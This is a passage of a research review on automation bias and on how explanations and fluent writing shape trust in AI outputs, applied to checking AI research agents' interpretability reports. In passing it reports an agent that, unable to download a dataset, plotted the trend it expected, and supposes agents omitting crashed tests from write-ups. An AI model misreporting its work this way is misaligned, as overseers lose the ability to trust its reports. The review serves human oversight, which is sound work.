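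Some findings that presentation persuades readers may not hold up, as research on brain images shows. McCabe and Castel reported in *Seeing is Believing* (2008) that students rated the reasoning in an article about the brain more highly when a brain image accompanied it. Michael and colleagues then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. In *On the (Non)persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), they combined their data with the original results and found that the image had little or no influence, so a picture's scientific look is not enough reason to assume that it persuades. Neither result settles what effect a clean circuit diagram has, because a circuit diagram, unlike a brain image, sets out the claim itself.

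### Plots that data scientists misread

Data scientists have much more in common with interpretability researchers than undergraduates do. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use two standard tools for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. The other tool builds a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and is simple enough to plot directly. Both tools relate a model's inputs to its outputs rather than identifying circuits inside a neural network.

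The team first observed 11 data scientists from one large technology company as they worked with a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced an odd spike in the plots at that age. The questions also covered five other common problems, such as duplicate categories and out-of-date data. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a problem, but the participants still found fewer than three of the six on average.

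Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One of the others saw the spike and explained it away: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants didn't realize they were having trouble, and on average they rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because the tools were popular and publicly available.

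The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the correct plots, and the rest saw scrambled ones that showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. Participants who saw the scrambled plots had less confidence in the underlying model, but they found the explanations as reasonable as the other group did and rated the model as equally ready for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating. Some of those who saw the scrambled plots seem to have noticed that something was odd without letting it affect their decision.

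Depending on the type of plot, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model.

Ease of reading helped participants in this survey. Those with GAM plots answered more questions correctly and found the work less demanding than those with SHAP plots. When the plots were scrambled, the GAM group also had less confidence in the model than the SHAP group did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two tools explained different models, though the models were similarly accurate. Still, it is a reason not to make reports deliberately hard to read, since making a plot of the evidence clearer also makes it easier to see when the evidence is wrong.

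In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had ready-made explanatory plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as those who had none, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but these did not help either. They attribute the results to satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. People gave more accurate answers when they were less confident, more sceptical, or found the tool harder to use, but these findings are exploratory and do not establish a cause.

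Experience may change how people use SHAP plots more than how well they perform. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The novices let the plots guide their exploration, while the experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively. On the questions afterwards, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The novices had looked at every plot, which helped them answer questions about the plots. Starting from a hypothesis probably helps more when the plots are wrong, but the study did not test this.

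### The feeling of having understood

A good explanation leaves readers feeling that they understand, but that feeling is unreliable. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. Most people found gaps they had not known about and lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts or procedures.

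When a researcher switches off all the name movers in the Mary and John circuit, the backup heads make up for nearly all of the loss. Someone who has followed the account of the circuit's heads will probably feel able to predict the result, and will probably expect the model to fail. Asking readers to make that prediction before they see the result would reveal this kind of gap in understanding, much as writing out the steps did for the zip.

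Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, arguing that scientists who use AI tools may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test, or that the tools are objective when they reflect the choices of the people who built them. The second belief is relevant to research agents. When an agent lists five hypotheses about an attention head and eliminates four, the fifth looks like the only one left, although the agent chose the list. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier work in psychology and anthropology, and they did not run an experiment to measure how often scientists fall for these illusions.

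### When polish is good evidence

It can still be reasonable to use presentation as a cue. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes the usual account, in which people treat fluency as a sign of truth because they have learned from experience that the two go together. Silva and colleagues suggest that they may go together because people mostly say what they believe, and because a fact has one true version but many false ones, so any particular falsehood should come up less often. Careful researchers also tend to write carefully, and people who don't understand their own results usually have trouble explaining them clearly.

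The strength of polish as evidence of sound work depends on how much more common it is in sound reports than in unsound ones. Suppose that 70 of every 100 reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound reports are polished but only 40% of the unsound ones are. Then 56 of the 68 polished reports are sound, or 82%, compared with 14 of the 32 unpolished ones, or 44%. In this example, a busy reader has good reason to concentrate on the polished reports.

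Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The odds that a report is sound start at 70 to 30. Polish is twice as likely in sound work, so the odds double to 140 to 30, which is again 82%. The general form is:

odds after seeing the polish = odds before × (chance of polish if sound ÷ chance of polish if unsound)

If an AI writes all 100 reports and polishes every one, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds do not change. A polished report is then sound 70% of the time, the same as a report picked at random. A reader who keeps the old habit, which used to work, will still believe each polished report with 82% confidence. They will expect 18 of every 100 to be wrong, but 30 will be.

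Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified probable use of a language model from the words in each abstract, and scored the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

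More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in all three archives studied, which cover fields from physics to law, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. In terms of the example, the ratio for AI-assisted papers had dropped below 1. If complex writing were only 0.8 times as likely in sound work as in unsound work, a reader who was 70% confident that a paper was sound should drop to about 65% after seeing complex writing.

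This result may not apply to fluent prose, because writing that is complex by this measure is harder to read and so almost the opposite of fluent. Kusumegi and colleagues treat complexity as a traditional sign of effort and expertise, so their result concerns how such a sign loses its value and does not measure the value of clear prose. The comparison is also not causal. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, so the most complex of them may be those that relied on AI most heavily. Reviewers may also have recognised machine-sounding prose and marked it down.

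Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But reviewers in their data gave the more complex AI-assisted papers lower scores, which suggests that the language did not fool these reviewers very well. The result is better evidence that experts stopped treating complex language as a sign of good research than that it kept misleading them. The data also come from a period when models were much weaker and people used them mostly to help write up research that people had done.

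A lab that uses research agents is closer to the extreme case in the example, because the same model writes up both successes and failures. Smooth sentences are then unlikely to distinguish good work from bad, but some features of a report still will, such as an exact prediction made before the intervention.

People can learn to stop relying on a cue, and even to reverse it. In experiments that Silva and colleagues describe and extend, participants judged 60 easy statements and learned after each one whether they had been right. All the false statements appeared in clear colours and all the true ones in faint colours. In an earlier study by Unkelbach, people trained this way then favoured faint statements even when they did not know the answer. Silva and colleagues found that the habit of believing repeated statements was harder to reverse. Interpretability researchers seldom get the kind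 of feedback that made this learning possible, because months may pass before anyone finds out whether a claim about a mechanism was right, if anyone ever does.

None of these experiments kept the findings of an interpretability report fixed, varied only its polish, and measured what interpretability researchers believed. Khan and colleagues' circuits would make such an experiment fairly easy to run. Experimenters could write a plain and a polished version of each correct and incorrect description, show each reader one version of each, and compare how many incorrect descriptions readers accept in each style.

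## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

A claim about a mechanism fits in one sentence, and most of the report around it explains why the reader should believe it. A good explanation should make readers more likely to accept a right claim and to notice a wrong one. An explanation that only persuades will make them more likely to accept right and wrong claims alike. Researchers have measured the two effects separately with exam questions, trivia, product reviews and mazes, where they know the right answers.

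### One exam answer, presented in five ways

In the study by Palod and colleagues, high-school graduates judged whether AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges were right. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they would have to rely on what was on the screen.

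The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. One group of 25 people saw only the answer. A second group also saw the raw reasoning, or trace, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. The fourth group saw an argument for the answer by another model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was. The fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

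| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Answer and case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
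| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. That gap was wider with every kind of explanation. Acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, and 14 points higher with the case for the answer. Acceptance of wrong answers was no higher with the trace, but 4 points higher with the case for the answer.

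These figures fit poorly with the abstract, in which Palod and colleagues call traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative". They also write that, compared with the answer alone, only the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but their figures show that the summary did too. In the introduction they report that explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

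### What 25 people per group can show

Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and probably more, because each person contributed four of the judgements. The 4-point rise among people shown the case for the answer is well within that margin. Detecting a rise of that size reliably would have required about 2,500 judgements of wrong answers per group, from more than 600 people.

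People accepted more right answers when they saw the trace or the case for the answer than when they saw the answer alone. These are the only differences from the answer alone that exceed their margins of error, and they just exceed them. They don't establish that the explanations were informative, because the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers widened by less than its own margin of error. The explanations could have informed people or only persuaded them.

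Palod and colleagues' significance tests do not settle the matter either, because they compared every other group only with the one that saw arguments for and against the answer. Testing the abstract's claim would require comparing the trace, the summary and the case for the answer with the answer alone. Two of their twelve tests on people's judgements were significant. Compared with people who saw both sides, people who saw only the case for the answer accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. In a plain comparison of the percentages, the rate of correct judgements was 7.3 points higher among people who saw both sides than among those who saw only the answer, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

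Arguments for and against an answer may also work mainly by making people cautious. People who saw them accepted both right and wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than people who saw the trace. In the one example that Palod and colleagues print, the answer is right, and the arguments against it list mistakes someone could make, such as getting the sign of an integral wrong, but do not identify a mistake in the answer.

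Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Suppose the percentages in the table are exact and each reader judges the same 100 claims, 70 of them right. Someone who reads both sides will accept about 2 fewer wrong claims than someone who reads the trace, but also about 5 fewer right ones. The caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true in safety research.

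Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They called the case for the answer helpful most often (83%) and the trace least often (57%). People who found a trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who did not find it helpful accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answers, though, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

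### Larger studies of agreement

There is firmer evidence elsewhere that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

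No kind of explanation made people's final decisions significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone did. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score and 88% when highlights supported the AI's choice. For both beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explaining the choice improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after each question whether they had been right.

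For each kind of review, about 100 people per condition judged 50 reviews each, which gave some 800 judgements of wrong recommendations per condition. Those judgements all concerned the same eight reviews, so the results could partly reflect peculiarities of those eight.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two likeliest answers, which resembles giving arguments for and against. This did no better overall than explaining one. They then had the AI argue for a second answer only when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended. But doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then work out the right answer, and people's final decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

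In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated explanations from sources (links to outside pages). They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
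| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the AI gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement in every case. Averaged over answers with and without sources, it added about 9 percentage points when the AI was right and 7 when it was wrong, so explanations mostly made people agree more whether or not the AI was right. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

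Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations less often than with the consistent ones (69.7% versus 83.3%). Most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved, even though the explanations were at most 180 words and required no special knowledge.

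### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit the AI chose, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

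In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with a highlighted path as without one. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by saying that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Following a highlighted path through a large maze takes far less effort than solving it, but in a small maze the path saves little effort.

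The researchers then described the same path through the maze in words, as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". The list contained all the information in the highlighted line, but people who had it accepted wrong exits as often as people who had no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

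Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive may describe its reasoning accurately, but it doesn't show whether the review is positive. The AI may have a credible reason for a wrong answer, or it may give a bad reason for a right one, which could lead a careful reader to reject the right answer.

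Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their count, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, and those were the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, which makes the match less impressive.

A later result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's classification of the written arguments for LSAT questions as explanations that do not allow verification. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding a language model's explanations to the AI's answers increased people's agreement with right answers to LSAT questions from 62.5% to 89.2%. The share of the AI's wrong answers that people corrected also rose, from 27.5% to 47.5%. With the explanations, people got 72.5% of the questions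 right, whereas the model alone got 60%. Fok and Weld could reply that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a sufficiently clear argument against the text. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT arguments were at most two sentences long, and they wrote one in support of every option, including the wrong ones. If so, verifiability depends on how an explanation is written as well as on the task, which Fok and Weld accept when they describe it as a matter of degree.

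### Checking a mechanism claim by reading

Fok and Weld limit their argument to advice on individual decisions and exclude the use of explanations to debug or audit models. But a reader who must accept or reject one claim about a mechanism is making an individual decision, so the argument should apply there too.

Someone checking a path through a maze can look at the maze, but someone reading a report about an attention head does not have the network in front of them. The plots and ablation results are the agent's account of what happened when it ran its code, and that account can be false, as with the agent that could not download a dataset and plotted the trend it expected. Careful reading can show whether the conclusion follows from the reported numbers, but to find out whether the numbers are real, the reader has to open the notebook or rerun the experiment.

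Readers can still spot some wrong claims just by reading. One of Khan and colleagues' agents hypothesised that an MLP layer gathers features from earlier words, which anyone who knows how transformers work could have rejected at once.

Other wrong claims contain nothing impossible. A report on the Llama circuit for adding three numbers could accurately cite the logit-lens reading at the last MLP layer and conclude that the layer writes the answer. That conclusion would be well explained and consistent with the evidence shown, but it would be wrong, because the model adds almost as well without that layer. Readers can therefore refute a mechanism claim from a report more easily than they can confirm it. In the maze, the claim that the exit is reachable is easier to confirm, because a valid path proves it, while a path through a wall does not rule out another route.

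Many mechanism claims are also comparative, such as the claim that one head is the main carrier of a number. Fok and Weld predict that seeing the path to one exit would not much help someone find the nearest of a maze's three exits, but that seeing the shortest path to each would. Nobody has tested this prediction in their maze, but the logic applies to circuits. A reader who sees only the effect of ablating the named head cannot judge whether it is the main one, but could at least compare the heads if the report gave the same measurement for every head in the circuit.

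### From exam candidates to specialists

Interpretability researchers know far more about transformers than Palod and colleagues' participants knew about the exam problems. The closest comparison in that study is the minority of cases in which participants said they knew the answer immediately, then wrote it down before seeing the AI's. When shown only the AI's answer, they judged 80% of these cases correctly, and they did no better with any kind of explanation. The samples are very small (the 61.5% for arguments on both sides could be 8 cases out of 13), but it makes sense that people who can work out the answer themselves gain little from an explanation.

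A specialist reading about a component nobody has studied is more like the participants who said they might solve the problem given more time. In those cases, people judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, 52% with the summary, 62% with the trace and 64% with arguments for and against. These groups are larger but still small, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to experts, and Kim and colleagues give a similar warning about people who already know enough to engage with the content.

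The AI answers also differ from those a laboratory would get today, because newer models have since surpassed the ones that wrote them. A stronger model should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, which would make readers rely more on checks outside the text.

Specialists can make such checks because they can open the code and rerun an intervention, but being able to check doesn't ensure that people will do so or reach the right answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could check an answer by clicking a link, but 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click.

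## When people stop checking what a machine tells them

Psychologists first studied the failure to check a machine in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring of a flight. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called the tendency automation bias and distinguished two errors it causes. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

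### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew a simple simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The sessions contained 100 events in all.

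Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events handled correctly (average) | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
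| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They still did better overall, because the aid gained them about 11 events and lost them about 6, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The aid could easily have done more harm than good if it had been wrong more often, or if its errors had mattered more than its successes.

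The students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). The students were sceptical but relied on the aid anyway. Doubt helped a little, since students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions, although part of Skitka's text describes this correlation the wrong way round. The strongest predictor of following wrong instructions was a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (r = 0.66).

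In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid. A second person made no difference to either error, perhaps because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either. Students who had learned about the two errors in training followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 of six against 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

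### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two decades of such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and explained both errors in terms of attention. When people have several tasks competing for their attention, they stop attending to whatever the machine seems to be handling. Omission errors happen because nobody is watching the gauge. Commission errors can happen because the person never looks at the gauge that contradicts the instruction, or looks at it without taking in what it shows. The longer the machine runs without a visible failure, the easier it becomes to look less often. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not reliably prevent it.

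The reader of an interpretability report has the agent's notebook in place of the gauges, and beyond that the network itself. Suppose an agent writes that Llama's last MLP layer produces the answers to sums, although the ablation in its notebook shows that the layer hardly matters. A reader makes an error of commission by accepting the claim without opening the notebook, or by scrolling past the ablation without thinking about what it implies.

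An omission error begins with something the report leaves out. If an agent's causal test crashed five times and the write-up doesn't mention it, a reader may assume the test went well. This error is harder to avoid when reading a report than in the simulator. A student could see a gauge enter the red zone, but a reader has to open the notebook to find the crashes, and even the notebook won't show an experiment the agent never thought of.

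Checking was also easier in the simulator, because its gauges were always right and users could read them at a glance. Interpretability researchers have no instrument that is always right, and their most useful check, rerunning the decisive intervention, can take hours.

### When a check is worth the time

The trade-off between effort and benefit that Vasconcelos and colleagues used to explain their maze results also gives a simple rule for a reader of reports. Checking a claim is worthwhile when

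perceived chance of error × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes 2.2 hours, a figure from a study in which experts rechecked interpretability findings, and building on a false claim would waste 20 hours. A reader who thinks the claim has a 30% chance of being wrong expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 hours by skipping the check, so the check is worth doing. If fluent prose lowers the perceived risk to 5%, the expected loss is only 1 hour and the check no longer seems worthwhile. The expected loss equals the time the check takes when the risk is 11%.

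The fluent prose changes only how risky a claim seems. If 30% of such claims are still wrong, a reader who stops checking saves 2.2 hours per claim but loses an average of 6. Not checking makes sense given the risk the reader perceives, which is one reason that urging people to be careful may achieve little.

A smaller change in perceived risk can also stop a reader from checking. In the earlier example, a reader who still trusted polished writing as much as it deserved before AI wrote every report perceived an 18% risk when the true risk was 30%. With 20 hours at stake, that reader would still check, because their perceived expected loss of 3.6 hours is above the 2.2 hours at which checking becomes worthwhile. With 10 hours at stake, they would perceive an expected loss of only 1.8 hours and skip the check, although the true expected loss is 3 hours. Fluent writing therefore affects checking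 most for claims of moderate importance. People will check the most important claims anyway, and the least important are not worth checking at either level of risk.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only half of all errors, its benefit halves and the break-even risk in the first example rises from 11% to 22%. The rule also doesn't specify whose hours to count. A false claim might waste 20 hours of a laboratory's time but only 5 hours for the person reading it, who would then save time by not checking at a 30% risk. The rule is also of little use for omissions, because a reader who doesn't suspect that anything is missing has no risk estimate to put into the formula.

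In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But the same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. A reader can therefore make the mistake of cutting effort without also deferring too much to the AI.

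### Accepting the AI's figure when rejecting it means more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several parts of this calculation on 2,784 American online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, basing the errors on those that real language models make. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

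Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. As the researchers had predicted, these workers accepted more of the wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for who the workers were and how long they spent. The extra work made people less willing to reject figures but did not reduce their overall accuracy. A laboratory creates a similar pressure if it expects anyone who rejects an agent's account of an attention head to say what the head really does.

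Two other changes had no effect. The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. This should have changed the perceived risk, but both groups treated the later figures the same way. The other change was a bonus for accuracy, but it was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth of workers, so it gave most of them little reason to look harder. Raising the bonus did work in the maze study.

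Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Among the workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They were still more accurate overall because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. The same scepticism might have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right nine times out of ten.

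The kind of error made the largest difference to how often workers caught it. They caught 82% of errors in which the figure had wrong digits and about 77% of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. These were online workers with no background in carbon accounting, and interpretability researchers would probably do much better on conceptual errors in their own field. The order is still likely to carry over to some extent, because anyone who compares two lines can see a wrong layer number, but a reader has to understand the logit lens to notice that its reading does not show what causes the answer.

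### Pathologists and doctors

Experts also give up correct judgements when a machine disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again with help from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test.

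In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a specialist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of the cutoff, where the AI's estimate also was. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or the specialist had already been wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, since specialists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and nobody repeated the task unaided.

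With no time limit, the AI reduced the average error in specialists' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But it did not improve decisions that depended on whether an estimate was above or below 25%. Specialists followed the AI from the wrong side of that line to the correct side 29 times, and from the correct side to the wrong side 38 times.

For half of the images, a countdown gave the specialists ten seconds. They abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without it, 19 times out of 280 in each case. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (28 points on average, against 19 without it), and specialists generally moved further towards the AI's figure. More experienced specialists moved less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a ten-second clock imitates poorly.

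A randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 also studied automation bias, using a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

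These doctors scored 73.3% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no inserted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was around 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, so the gap combines the harm of following bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial cannot show how the doctors would have done without AI.

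In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to a summary by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*. Bokov and colleagues also cite reviews from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. In medicine, as in the flight simulator, help that is usually good leads people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

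### Experts at their own work

The best case for expecting less automation bias from interpretability researchers comes from Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. It compared studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Nine of them found automation bias and four did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In two more, the participants had expert knowledge, but the task was not part of their work. The studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker bias, and these included all four that found none.

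Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias seen elsewhere comes from people who have no reason to review the AI's advice properly. That would be good news for laboratories, whose researchers care whether a claim is true. However, the evidence is thin. The survey's stated total is nine studies, but its groups of five, two and three add up to ten. More importantly, the studies differed in their tasks and AI systems as well as their participants, so expertise and motivation may not explain the different results.

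The pathology study, published after the survey, fits its conclusion fairly well: the specialists were doing a routine part of their job and seldom abandoned a correct judgement. The results from the Pakistani doctors fit it less well, but those doctors were diagnosing invented patients and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Other studies of professionals are harder to reconcile with it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of experience. In one of Mosier's studies, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

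Like the experts in the survey, interpretability researchers know their subject and have reason to care about the answer. But a pathologist can look at the same tissue as the AI and form an estimate in seconds, while a researcher reading about an unstudied attention head has only the agent's account until someone runs an experiment. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed missed most of the problems in an unfamiliar dataset, even though they were using tools from their own field.

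Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis, and that forming one first can lead to more accurate decisions. A reader of an agent's report nearly always sees the agent's hypothesis first. Designers can use a technique called cognitive forcing to reverse this order.

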